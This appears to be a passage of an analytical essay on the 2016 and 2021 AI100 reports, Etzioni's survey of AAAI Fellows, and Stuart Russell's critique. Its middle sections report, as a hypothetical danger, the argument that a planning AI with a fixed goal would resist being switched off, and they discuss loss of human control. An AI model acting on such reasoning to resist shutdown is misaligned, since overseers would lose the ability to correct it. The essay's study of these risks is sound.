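Older researchers had also heard grand promises before. The panel wrote that by the 1980s, after some thirty years of work, the field "still could boast no significant practical successes". Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who writes a blog on technology and innovation, recalled in his commentary on the report that researchers had once tried to program computers to play chess without understanding how champions think, and had abandoned such ambitious approaches after years of disappointment. People who knew this history had reason to doubt that machines would soon outthink them. But experts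 had sometimes been too cautious. The panel described the progress of driverless cars between 2004 and 2012 as "speedy and surprising".

Some harms from AI already existed. American states used algorithms to estimate how likely prisoners were to reoffend, and considered the results in parole decisions. Such software can infer race from data such as zip codes, even if nobody enters race as a factor. Some speech recognition worked poorly for women and for people with accents. If the public and its representatives have limited time for the risks of AI, attention to robot uprisings leaves less for problems like parole software. The panel never made this argument so directly, though it did write that society was underinvesting in research on AI's social effects. The argument depends on the two subjects competing for the same people and money, and some work, such as developing better methods for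 checking what a system will do, would help with both.

Stone's comments to Stanford News when the report came out fit this view. He expected specialised applications to become more common and useful by 2030, and to improve the economy and the quality of life. He also expected them to create "profound challenges" for jobs and incomes, which he said people should begin to address at once.

### What the panel asked for

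The panel's policy advice follows from its picture of many specialised systems with immediate effects. It made three recommendations:

- **Expertise in government.** Officials at every level should be able to understand and analyse AI. Without that ability, they might refuse to permit a promising application, or simply take the word of industry and approve a sensitive one that nobody had properly vetted.
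- **Freedom to investigate.** Governments should remove obstacles to research on the fairness, security, privacy and social effects of AI. The panel named two American statutes, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which left it unclear whether academics and journalists could legally take apart a company's AI system to see how it worked.
- **Money.** Governments and private funders should pay for more studies of AI's effects on society, by teams drawn from several disciplines.

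Safety is a small part of this advice. The panel included methods to "assess and affect the safety" of AI among the questions that the new funding should support, and it wanted experts in government partly so that they could judge safety. It also advised designers to build systems that explain their decisions, partly to prevent "drastic failures". Its pages on robotics described the technical problem of having a robot learn by trial and error without harming itself or anyone else. The panel did not ask for research on how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. That is consistent with its belief that nobody was about to build such a machine, but it left unanswered Horvitz's question about what people could do in advance.

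The panel's consensus was that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided", because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ so much from one domain to another. Horvitz repeated the point almost word for word in his slides of December 2016. The United States already regulated by sector, with the Food and Drug Administration overseeing diagnostic software, the Federal Aviation Administration drones, and the Securities and Exchange Commission automated trading. The panel wanted such agencies to learn about AI and adapt their rules. It expected pressure for "more" and "tougher" regulation, but thought rules that stifled innovation or drove it abroad would do harm.

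The panel noticed one case that fits regulation by sector poorly. Programmers often build software from ready-made components that various suppliers write for no particular use. The panel thought it neither feasible nor desirable to hold every supplier to the standards that the most critical uses demand, but it also thought it unwise to allow unregulated components in safety-critical systems. The only remedy it offered was greater expertise among regulators. General AI would raise the same difficulty in an extreme form, since a single system could be used in hospitals, banks and cars at once. Regulating by sector therefore made most sense if AI remained a collection of specialised tools, as the panel assumed. The panel allowed in general terms that this might change, telling policymakers to keep re-evaluating their policies because nobody could foresee future AI "with perfect clarity".

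### How the press and others read it

Neither Stanford nor the panel gave much prominence to the sentence about an imminent threat. Stanford News led its announcement with the city of 2030 and how to share the wealth AI would produce. The closest the announcement came to the subject of a threat was Grosz's remark that openness about the difficulties of AI would build trust and "avert unjustified fear and suspicion". The panel placed the report's main messages in the page margins, and none of them concerns a threat to humankind.

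Journalists singled out the sentence anyway. ScienceAlert reported that a team of experts had found "no evidence" that AI posed an imminent threat. This small change in wording makes the panel's judgement sound like the result of an investigation. ScienceAlert did add that AI lacked the capacity to plot world domination "for now, at least".

Digital Trends' headline, *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us*, went further than the report. The panel had written only that near-term systems were unlikely to choose to harm people, and had not studied a "next generation" of robots to answer this question. The article itself was more careful, telling readers they could stop worrying about robot attacks "at least anytime soon". But it took its key quotation from another magazine, Fast Company, and described the reassurance as the report's conclusion, although the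 sentence appears on page 4 and the report ends with a discussion of policy.

The same article quoted Stone as saying that some people feared robots would suddenly be able to do many unwanted things, and "do them spontaneously". He acknowledged that people could use any technology "in evil ways", but he was "highly optimistic" that on balance AI would improve the world. The panel made the same distinction on page 10 between machines that act on their own and people who misuse them.

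Some readers treated the passage as central to the report. Wladawsky-Berger quoted it in full as the "key finding", although he spent most of his commentary on definitions of AI and trends in research. That December, Horvitz put the sentences on threats and goals on their own slide, titled "On Concerns with 'Rise of the Machines'", after a slide that listed the eight domains. Other coverage included critics. One article, which gotcha! reposted, quoted Tegmark and Russell, who each agreed with part of the report and questioned another part.

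Two years later, the chairs of the committee and the panel described the report's reception in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018). They listed coverage by the New York Times, the Christian Science Monitor, NPR, the BBC and CBC radio, requests to translate the report into several languages, and its use in university courses. Finland's prime minister had invited Stone to speak when he announced a national AI strategy in February 2017. Grosz and Stone also wrote that the report had helped to shape a series of workshops sponsored by the White House science office and the reports that came out of them, and they cited the Obama administration's report on the future of AI. They gave no details, and the administration's report came out on 12 October 2016, six weeks after the panel's, so any influence on it must have been quick or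 informal.

Grosz and the panel's chair, Stone, left the sentence about an imminent threat out of their selection of the report's most important messages. They did discuss general AI, in stronger terms than the panel had used. The panel had written in 2016 that no general-purpose AI currently existed, and in 2018 Grosz and Stone wrote that such a capability "remains science fiction".

Some journalists still remembered the reassurance when the next AI100 report appeared in 2021. In its story on that report, GeekWire wrote that the first one had "downplayed concerns" about a "Terminator-style rise of the machines" and had warned that fear and suspicion would get in the way of making AI safe. GeekWire also mentioned the panel's expectation that automation could disrupt society, but not the city or the eight domains.

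## How safety researchers answered

Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell responded to the panel's report on 1 September 2016, the day it came out, when a reporter for MIT Technology Review asked for their views. Georgia Tech's *AI Wants to Be Your Bro, Not Your Foe* (2016), a notice about a professor there whom the reporter also interviewed, gives the date. gotcha! reposted the full article as *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*.

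The reporter began by saying the panel had concluded that AI was unlikely to enslave or eliminate humankind "within the next decade or so", although the panel had given neither odds nor a ten-year limit. Ronald Arkin, a Georgia Tech professor who studies autonomous weapons, welcomed the report as a change from the "constant barrage from the so-called experts of doom". Oren Etzioni, a panel member, thought the extreme hype was wrong and the fearmongering "not based on any data". He expected extremists to ignore the report.

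Tegmark agreed with the panel about AI's opportunities but thought it might have dismissed the risks from unforeseen technological shifts too hastily. He called the claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible "controversial", and said some AI researchers considered it "too pessimistic". The panel had offered the claim as good news, but it was also a pessimistic forecast of what the field could achieve, and Russell later built his main argument on that tension.

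Russell replied by e-mail that he agreed there was no cause for concern about an imminent threat. But he thought that the panel, by dismissing people who worried about the long term, had implied that AI posed no long-term risk, which he did not accept.

The panel never wrote that AI posed no long-term risk. Russell inferred that view from the report. The summary alone would be weak support for the inference, since a panel that looks ahead fifteen years can leave later decades open. But the panel also wrote in the overview that superhuman robots were probably not possible, and if so, they would never be a danger. It also wrote of "scare-mongering" without distinguishing careless journalists from researchers with a worked-out argument. Russell's reading was therefore fair, although the panel had only created that impression and had not defended it as a finding.

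Hardly anyone else in the field seems to have replied to the report itself. MIRI's newsletter for that month (2016) had one line on it, which pointed to an optimistic post by the panel member Astro Teller. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016), where Bostrom was director, did not mention the report when it described its work from July to September that year. Tegmark's remarks to the reporter are the nearest thing to a reply from the Future of Life Institute, where he was president. These groups may have seen little to answer, because the panel had written so little about general AI. A fuller exchange began three weeks later, over an article by Etzioni.

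### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

In February 2016, Bostrom spoke about superintelligence to an audience of mostly computer scientists at AAAI's annual conference in Phoenix. In the discussion afterwards, Etzioni drew laughs by pointing out that the talk contained no data, and he collected some himself a month later.

AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers whom the society honours for significant contributions to the field, usually over ten years or more. The survey had a single question. Etzioni gave the Fellows Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows replied, a response rate of 41 per cent. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), a summary by a group that collects forecasts about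 AI, gives the results:

| Answer | Share of replies | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published these figures in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016, under a headline announcing that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He had asked only about dates, so his argument also relied on treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He therefore grouped the Fellows who expected superintelligence after 2041 with those who never expected it, and together they made up 92.5 per cent of the replies.

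Russell had taken part in the survey and answered "more than 25 years". He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in the magazine that autumn with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that Etzioni had completely misconstrued Russell's answer by counting him among the unworried. Their central objection was that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2050 and feared it would kill everyone would have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2500 and looked forward to it.

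Bostrom had asked researchers about the threat in a 2014 survey with the philosopher Vincent Müller, which covered the hundred most cited AI researchers, among other groups. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell did not say how many of the hundred had replied, which is a real gap because they were criticising somebody else's survey.

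The two surveys hardly conflicted on timing. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had also given dates more than 25 years away for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI, an easier target than the one in Etzioni's survey. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that a more detailed comparison by Dafoe and Russell found that the two surveys had similar results. Dafoe was a research associate at the institute, so he was not neutral between Bostrom and Etzioni, but anyone can check this part of the argument from the published percentages.

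Dafoe and Russell quoted Bostrom's statement that it was "no part of the argument" in his book that a big breakthrough was near. He also thought that the median estimates of the experts he had surveyed gave too little probability to a late arrival. His case did not depend on an early date, so Etzioni's poll could not refute it. Dafoe and Russell compared Etzioni's reasoning to ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change because they lie more than 25 years ahead.

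Their warning against calling a technology impossible fits the AI100 report even more closely, though they did not mention the report. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, by their account, Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that a distinguished scientist's confidence is a poor substitute for an argument. It does not show that experts are usually wrong about what is impossible, and people tend to forget the many cases in which the doubters were right.

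In a rejoinder dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He thought everyone agreed that scientists should avoid personal attacks, that they should use data to judge statements about AI risk, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that they still differed on many details. He did not defend the 25-year horizon or explain how a question about dates could measure fear of a threat.

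The poll bears on the AI100 report, though neither side pointed this out. Three-quarters of the Fellows who replied expected somebody to build superintelligence eventually, whereas the panel had written that superhuman robots were probably not possible. Most senior researchers who gave an opinion therefore seem to have disagreed with the panel, according to a poll by one of its own members. Dafoe and Russell remarked that Etzioni could have run the headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence "inevitable", but that overstates the result in the other direction, since people can expect an event without thinking it unavoidable. More than half of the Fellows did not reply, and some who answered "never" may have thought that people would choose not to build such a machine. AAAI had sent out the question four months before the panel met in July to settle its main messages, so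 Etzioni may well have known the result by then.

### Russell's argument in *Human Compatible*

Russell returned to the panel's sentence in a chapter of his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype* gives the chapter's title as "The Not-So-Great AI Debate". He also turned the chapter into a magazine article, where the passage about AI100 has the same wording as in the long extract from the book in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020).

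Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, argued roughly as follows:

1. The long-term goal of AI research is to build machines with human-level or superhuman intelligence.
2. The panel told the public that superhuman robots were probably not possible. As far as Russell knew, serious AI researchers had never said such a thing in public before.
3. The panel offered "no arguments or evidence whatever". Russell doubted that there could be any, since it would have to show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms can outperform a human brain.
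4. The panel was therefore telling people not to worry because its own field would fail, at a time when researchers were breaking through "barrier after barrier". Russell compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.
5. A forecast of failure protects nobody if it turns out to be wrong. In Russell's words, "We cannot insure against future catastrophe simply by betting against human ingenuity."

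The third step is the strongest. Human brains are physical objects that evolved under tight limits on size and energy, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had reached the highest level of intelligence that physics allows. Russell did not prove that people will ever build something more intelligent, but he did not need to, because the panel had claimed this was impossible and had to give a reason.

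The first step is easier to dispute, because many AI researchers want to build better translators or safer cars and have no plans for a superhuman mind. Etzioni had told MIT Technology Review that one key area for future work was helping people and AI systems collaborate. Researchers with aims like these can deny that superhuman machines are possible without admitting failure, just as oncologists who work on particular cancers can doubt that anyone will find a single cure for all of them. The cancer analogy also suggests that the panel had deceived the public, but Russell gave no evidence that its members had ever promised superhuman AI.

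Russell also read the sentence more strictly than its context requires. The panel had written "probably" and "robots", whereas Russell described it as holding that "human-level or superhuman AI is impossible". The paragraph containing the sentence in AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) ends with a remark about Hollywood's "dystopian AI fantasies", which supports the narrower reading that the panel meant only the robots of films. But if the panel meant only that the films were silly, it could have said so after Tegmark objected on the day of publication. The 2021 panel annotated the 2016 report, but the summary of changes in Littman, Ajunwa and Berger's *Annotations on the 2016 Report* (2021) does not discuss the sentence.

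Russell suspected that the motive was tribalism, an instinct to "circle the wagons" against perceived attacks on AI. The panel's fear that alarm would turn people against useful technology gives this some support. A kinder explanation is that AI researchers had spent decades living down the field's careless early promises, and many had learned to avoid anything that looked like hype, including hype about danger. Neither explanation shows whether the sentence is true. Russell and Dafoe had rightly objected when Etzioni attacked Bostrom personally, and guessing at the panel's motives invites a milder form of the same objection.

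### Distance and goals

Someone who stops claiming that superintelligence is impossible can still say it is too far off to matter. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng had made this point by comparing it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that the right time to start work depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to respond, because nobody could know in advance how long the work would take.

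He also thought Ng had chosen the wrong comparison. Nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are spending heavily on more capable AI. A better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

The asteroid example is a good argument against waiting just because a danger is distant, but it is a weaker analogy for AI. Astronomers would know the asteroid's path and date of impact, and engineers would know what sort of object they had to deflect, whereas AI researchers in 2016 did not know what a superintelligent system would look like. Work done too early might concern the wrong kind of machine, so a supporter of the panel could reasonably prefer to study systems that already existed. To answer that objection, Russell needed to show that some of the danger was predictable before anyone knew the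 design.

He tried to do this with an argument about goals, aimed partly at another panel member, the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks had argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society while pursuing goals people had given it would have to understand the trouble it was causing them. Russell replied that it could understand the trouble and be indifferent to it. If the best plan for reaching a goal causes problems for people, they must care about something they left out of the goal. Bostrom calls the general principle the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Russell gave the example of a self-driving car, which will not start refusing addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver.

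Like Bostrom, Russell thought that a machine with almost any goal would resist interference, even without a fear of death. He explained that if the machine can plan, it can work out that it will fail at its task once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.

This directly challenges the panel's one stated reason for reassurance, that nobody had built a machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent". On Russell's account, an ordinary goal and enough ability to plan would produce the self-sustaining part without anyone building it. Dafoe and Russell had already written in 2016 that the risk did not require "spontaneous malevolent consciousness", and that it came from giving objectives to an optimising process more intelligent than the people who had specified them. MIRI's September 2016 newsletter quoted even Elon Musk, the best-known alarmist of the time, as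 saying that the biggest risk was an AI that faithfully followed a badly chosen objective, not one that developed a will of its own.

Russell's argument applies only to machines that pursue a fixed objective as far as they can, which he called the "standard model" of AI. He thought researchers should replace this model, so even on his account the danger depended on a choice of design. The argument includes no date or probability, but it gives researchers something to work on before superintelligence exists.

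### What remained in dispute

Nobody in this exchange claimed that AI was about to threaten humankind. Russell accepted the panel's sentence saying that no such threat was imminent, Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon, and none of the Fellows in Etzioni's poll expected it within ten years. The critics disputed the panel's sentence least, although journalists quoted it more than any other. It caused trouble mainly because readers could easily take "not imminent" to mean "not a risk", as Etzioni did when he treated the Fellows' late dates for superintelligence as a lack of concern.

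The disagreement over possibility was sharper, though it is not clear how many people sided with the panel. Its seventeen members signed a single text, and none of them seems to have defended the sentence in reply to Russell or Tegmark. Dafoe and Russell noted that "even Oren Etzioni" had acknowledged the long-term challenges. The reviewer at Slate Star Codex pointed out that Russell was defending a much weaker claim than the ones Bostrom had focused on. Russell assumed no sudden leap in ability or exotic technology, only that AI would overtake people at some point if progress continued, and that this might be worth worrying about. Many researchers would have agreed with the panel if it had attacked the idea of a rapid intelligence explosion, but it instead denied the most modest version of its opponents' view, which is the hardest to deny.

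The practical question was whether anybody should start work on controlling advanced AI straight away. Russell ended his chapter with a joke by Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex. In it, sceptics and believers both think that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research and that a couple of bright people should start on the preliminary aspects of the problem, but they state the two points in opposite order. This is probably close to the truth for many AI researchers, but it doesn't quite fit the AI100 report, because the panel had not recommended even a small effort on machines more capable than people.

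That effort was already under way. The week the report appeared, Russell announced the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with $5.6 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project. MIRI had just held a workshop on limiting an AI system's side effects. At Bostrom's institute, Stuart Armstrong was working with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind on a sequel to their paper on agents that people can safely interrupt, and DeepMind researchers were coming to Oxford for monthly seminars on technical safety. The sums and groups were small, so the work posed little threat to funding for anything else in the panel's report.

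Russell's own group was studying machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine treats an instruction as evidence of a person's wishes, not as a final command. If someone told it to make paperclips and then tried to turn it off, it would take this as a sign that it had misunderstood, and would let the person do so. The idea is appealing because such a machine has a reason to accept correction, whereas one with a fixed objective has a reason to resist it.

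The approach was far from complete, as the Slate Star Codex review explains. A machine that learns from evidence must start with some range of possibilities. Suppose a robot concludes that its owner values a paperclip at 80 cents, when she values it at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never considered that preferences might vary by day, no amount of evidence will teach it the truth. But if it considers every conceivable pattern, it will learn only what she wanted at one particular time and place. Russell conceded in 2019 that there was "no working example" of a system that solved this problem, although he thought current ideas in machine learning covered it in principle.

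## How the 2021 report changed the emphasis

AI100's second panel, which reported on 16 September 2021, only partly answered Russell's criticism. The panel wrote mostly about harm that AI was already doing, and it gave loss of control two sentences in its answer on dangers. But in its answer on general AI, it did not repeat the claim Russell had attacked hardest, that superhuman machines are probably impossible.

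AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) is 82 pages long. Its seventeen authors worked under Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, and could not meet in person because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

### From one city to a list of questions

The Standing Committee responded to the complaint that the first panel had been too narrow. In 2019 it funded two workshops, chosen from more than 100 proposals. One studied software that predicts human behaviour, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and the other studied AI in the care of sick and elderly people. That summer the committee wrote a new charge, on AI's influence in everyday life, and removed the restriction to North America.

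The committee also changed the form of the report. It set twelve standing questions, which it hoped later panels would answer again every five years, and added two more from the workshops. The standing questions cover topics such as advances, open challenges, public sentiment, the role of governments, the prospects for more general AI and the most pressing dangers.

This mattered for the argument with safety researchers. The 2016 panel could deal with general AI in about a dozen sentences because its charge was about a city, but any panel that takes on the standing questions has to address the subject properly. The question on dangers is less helpful because it asks for the "most pressing" ones, which encourages a panel to list what is already happening, as the 2030 horizon did in 2016. Someone who shared Russell's view that the work might take decades could call a distant danger pressing,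 but the question does not prompt anyone to consider that.

The 2016 panel had not answered these questions, so a direct comparison would not be possible until a third report. In the meantime, the 2021 panel annotated phrases in the 2016 text to show what had changed. Julie Shah, the only person to sit on both panels, led that work.

### Who answered

Littman said the 2021 panel was almost half social scientists and half computer scientists, according to Brown University's *New report assesses progress and risks of artificial intelligence* (2021). The 2016 panel had included a few social scientists, but AI researchers had dominated it. Littman said he was surprised at how much the social scientists on the 2021 panel knew about AI. They included Steven Sloman, a psychologist, and Shannon Vallor, a philosopher who specialises in the ethics of AI. Karen Levy and Morgan Currie had helped organise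 the 2019 workshops.

At least five members of the 2016 panel had sat on the AAAI panel of 2008–09, but only one of the seventeen 2021 authors had, Craig Boutilier of Google. Horvitz had left the Standing Committee in 2019, and Stone now chaired it. No one on the 2016 or 2021 panel listed an affiliation with an organisation devoted to long-term risks. The clearest change was the larger share of social scientists in 2021, and the second report pays much more attention to how existing systems affect particular groups.

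### The dangers the panel named

In AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021), the panel began with misuse, overuse and deliberate abuse, which it thought were growing as AI became more useful. It called machines that can spy and kill at scale a particularly visible danger, then devoted most of its answer to four subtler ones.

The first was *techno-solutionism*, the belief that AI can solve any social problem, when it is only a tool. A system that speeds up social services can become rigid and turn away migrants or others whose cases do not fit. People may also assume that software is less biased than a person. Amazon had to discard a recruiting tool in 2018 because it had learned from past hiring data to disfavour women. Toby Walsh, a panel member, gave another example in Axios' *When AI breaks bad* (2021). Australia had just announced a trial in which police would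 use facial recognition to check that people in quarantine were at home, and Walsh complained that nobody had debated it.

The panel's second concern was that people mistake probabilities for facts. Courts increasingly use commercial software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and a judge may treat the estimate as a near certainty, though the tools' designers had warned against this. The estimate may also rest on poor evidence. An audit of one program that screened job applicants found that it associated good performance most strongly with being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse. Crime-forecasting software has a similar weakness. A 2016 study of one American city found that such software predicted a disproportionate amount of crime in areas with more poor and non-white residents.

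The panel used its strongest language on disinformation, saying AI could be "a threat to democracy and a tool for fascism". It described faked videos and automated accounts that imitate public agreement, and it feared that people would stop believing in any objective truth. It gave weaker evidence for this danger than for the others, explaining what criminals, hostile states and extremists could do with the technology but not how many people such campaigns had persuaded.

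The 2021 report's clearest example of unintended discrimination by software came from medicine. The health-services company Optum had an algorithm to decide which patients would benefit from extra care. Its designers left out race but included each patient's predicted future cost. Care for Black patients cost $1,800 a year less on average than care for other patients with the same medical needs, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. The panel also warned that companies tend to sell the same prediction system to many hospitals, where it may fail because doctors order tests differently. Staff then alternate between ignoring the system and trusting it when it is wrong.

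These cases are better evidence than most of the 2016 panel's warnings, because they had already happened. The 2021 panel was less careful when it generalised. It wrote that all technology is the product of a biased system, and that biased medical algorithms could contribute to a loss of "human biodiversity", without supporting either claim. It also gave no figures on whether biased software treats people worse than the biased officials and recruiters whose decisions it learned from. A hospital or court would need to know this before choosing between them.

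Walsh and Liz Sonenberg, a member of the Standing Committee, compared the report to those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in *Artificial intelligence is now part of our everyday lives*, published in The Conversation. The comparison is generous, because the climate panel states how likely many of its findings are, and the AI100 panel did not do this for the dangers it listed.

### Public sentiment

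The 2016 panel had worried that "scare-mongering" would turn people against useful technology. The 2021 panel still thought the media exaggerated both the promise and the threat of AI, but it gave journalists some credit for making the public aware of legitimate concerns about bias, secrecy and inequality. In the 2017–18 session of the US Congress, members mentioned AI and related terms more than ten times as often as in earlier sessions. Campaigners in Europe, the United States, China and Britain were resisting the indiscriminate use of facial recognition.

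The panel treated this resistance as a reasonable response to a real problem. It wanted researchers to talk with the public and involve people in decisions, as well as educate them. For the same reason, its view of trust differed from that of the 2016 panel, which had hoped that good practice would help build trust in AI. The 2021 panel wrote that developers should consult the people affected while designing a system, so that the system deserves to be trusted.

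The 2016 panel had warned that "fear and suspicion" would lead to missteps, and had described the benefits that could follow if society approached AI "with a more open mind". In an annotation to that page, the 2021 panel wrote that it was "less sanguine about open-mindedness", because developers who built first and looked for benefits later had harmed vulnerable people and produced systems that became hard to remove. The concern had shifted from people being too frightened of AI to developers being too careless with it.

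### The two reports side by side

The annotations and the full answers make it possible to compare the panels on particular points.

| Subject | 2016 panel | 2021 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | "Care must be taken", and well-deployed tools could reduce it | Technical fixes can solve only part of the problem |
| City life | Parking problems would become obsolete | Some such passages could count as techno-solutionism |
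| Media companies that control what people see | Society might find ways to prevent their emergence | "Arguably, they emerged" |
| Regulation | Remove impediments to innovation and research | Less about impediments, more support for oversight |
| Jobs | AI "is poised to replace people" in some work | Fears of wide disruption had been premature |
| General AI | Does not exist; superhuman robots "probably" impossible | Does not exist; progress on three abilities that lead towards it |
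| Loss of control | No cause for concern about an imminent threat | The implications are becoming "more concerning" |

In their own comparison, Littman and colleagues wrote that many harms were "no longer hypothetical". They also noted that the 2016 text tended to pair each possible harm with an abstract promise that "careful deployment" would lead to something better. Most of the rows above support this.

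The 2021 panel was calmer about jobs than the 2016 panel, because AI had not yet had large effects on the economy as a whole, and inequality in many countries had risen mostly before companies used much AI. It called the 2016 panel's three policy recommendations "great suggestions" and thought the two reports agreed on regulation "in broad strokes". It judged some of the 2016 forecasts too cautious and others too optimistic, including the prediction that people would widely adopt self-driving cars by 2020.

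### General AI and human values

In AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, the panel wrote that the field had pursued two goals since its beginning, narrow AI for particular tasks and general AI with the flexibility of human intelligence. This is a partial concession to Russell, who had argued that human-level AI was the field's long-term aim. Existing methods were "still far from" general AI, the panel judged, but researchers had made important progress on three abilities:

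- **Learning without labels.** A program can learn from ordinary text by guessing missing words, so nobody has to mark the right answers by hand. Given "I really enjoyed reading your...", it learns to prefer "book" to "bicycle". Engineers do this with *transformers*, neural networks that give most weight to the relevant parts of a long sequence.
- **Learning many tasks.** Training a network on a new task often makes it forget the old ones. Researchers had found ways to reduce this, for example by teaching a network general-purpose patterns that it can adapt to a new task with few examples.
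- **Transferring skills.** Reinforcement learning usually depends on rewards that a programmer defines for one task. Some researchers were instead rewarding programs for exploring something new, which could be useful in any setting.

AlphaGo's successors learned without human games, and one design learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. But each trained player could still play only the game it had trained on, so the panel concluded that only the method was general.

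The panel thought AI still lacked common sense, by which it meant broad knowledge of the world, a grasp of cause and effect, and the ability to see analogies. It wrote that AI might never acquire common sense or general intelligence without being "more tightly coupled to the physical world". This claim is much better than the one about superhuman robots because it concerns abilities that researchers can test for. The doubt is also conditional, since engineers could in principle connect a system to the world through robots and sensors. However, the panel gave no date or probability, and it did not discuss what would follow if researchers succeeded.

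The panel discussed human values under a separate question, AI100's *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?* It suggested that the most inspiring challenge might be to build machines that cooperate with people and make decisions "aligned with fluid and complex human values and preferences". Safety researchers use the term *alignment* for the problem of giving powerful AI goals that match what people want.

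The panel argued that researchers who aim only to raise a test score will neglect whatever the test leaves out. It cited the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that paying people for the measurable part of a job can make them do the rest badly. The panel thought some biases in AI came from this kind of neglect. Russell had made a similar point about machines with badly chosen goals.

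The panel's main concern, however, was that people disagree about values. It thought it naive to expect researchers to find one set of universal values and build it into a machine. Even a ban on killing has exceptions that vary between societies, and a system built around Western trade-offs would violate other people's values. The panel wanted machines that could adapt to local norms and justify their decisions to independent reviewers. Building such machines is hard however capable they are, but it would not by itself ensure that people could stop a machine more capable than themselves.

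### What became of the reassurance

The panel's clearest statement on control is in its answer on dangers. As AI systems become more capable and more deeply embedded in society, it wrote, "the implications of losing meaningful control over them become more concerning". It then reported new research on making AI less dependent on explicit objectives, which are easy to specify wrongly. For both points, it cited Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* and a progress report from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley.

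The 2021 panel also mentioned Russell in its annotations. In response to the 2016 preface's phrase "compatible with human cognition", it noted that he had since published *Human Compatible*, about building powerful AI whose objectives are consistent with human values. The panel added that the key to keeping such systems under human control might be to think of AI as augmenting human intelligence, not replacing it. It did not mention that the book attacks the 2016 report, and it did not annotate the 2016 sentences about an imminent threat, machines with lasting goals, and superhuman robots.

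One could fairly conclude that AI100 had come to agree with its critics. The 2021 panel treated loss of control as a growing concern, called alignment a grand challenge for the field, and referred readers to the research group of its leading critic, Russell. It also replaced the 2016 report's unqualified doubt that superhuman machines are possible with a conditional doubt about one way of building general AI. All of these changes bring the report closer to Russell's position, and the last concedes the point on which the 2016 panel was weakest.

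But the panel worried overwhelmingly about the present. After discussing control, it spent one sentence on spying and killing before turning to "subtler dangers at present", and none of the four headings that followed concerned control. The terms "superintelligence" and "existential risk" do not appear in its answers on dangers, general AI or grand challenges, or in its conclusions. Its annotation on general AI says both reports found that no such system existed, as if the two panels had agreed. Brown University's announcement of the report said the panel "does not envision a dystopian scenario" in which superintelligent machines take over the world, and that the real dangers were more subtle. That was the university's summary, but the announcement quoted Littman throughout, and he evidently saw no need for a different message.

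Oren Etzioni's reaction also suggests that the old position had largely survived. Etzioni, a 2016 panellist who had complained about fearmongering, told GeekWire that the new report "eschews sensationalism". His only quibble was that it might understate AI's economic effect, because companies such as Apple and Google build AI into products that people buy for other reasons.

On balance, the panel had become more worried about what companies, police forces and hospitals were doing with AI, and only slightly more worried about losing control of it. It neither defended nor withdrew the 2016 reassurance. In AI100's *Conclusions*, it told researchers to recognise that "complete autonomy is not the eventual goal for AI systems". That is a sensible aim for the field, but it did little to address safety researchers' worry that developers might pursue autonomy anyway, or get more of it than they intended.

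### What the panel missed about language models

The 2021 panel knew about the language models that would later change the debate about AI. It described OpenAI's GPT-3, which was trained on over one trillion words and could write news stories, poems and computer code. It noted that performance seemed to improve steadily as models and their training data grew. It also saw "great potential" in interactive chat and called transformers a promising tool for building more general AI.

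Even so, the 2021 report expected progress with this approach to slow. It said that language models did not understand texts deeply, which was "fundamentally limiting their utility in many sensitive applications". They could beat people on factual quizzes, but partly by exploiting accidental patterns in the tests. Using them well meant finding jobs where "incomplete mastery still provides value". The panel thought that generalising robustly would probably require combining statistical learning with logic. Its answer on engineering strategy listed shortages of computing power and data among the limits facing general-purpose methods, and concluded that "the recent dominance of deep learning may be coming to an end".

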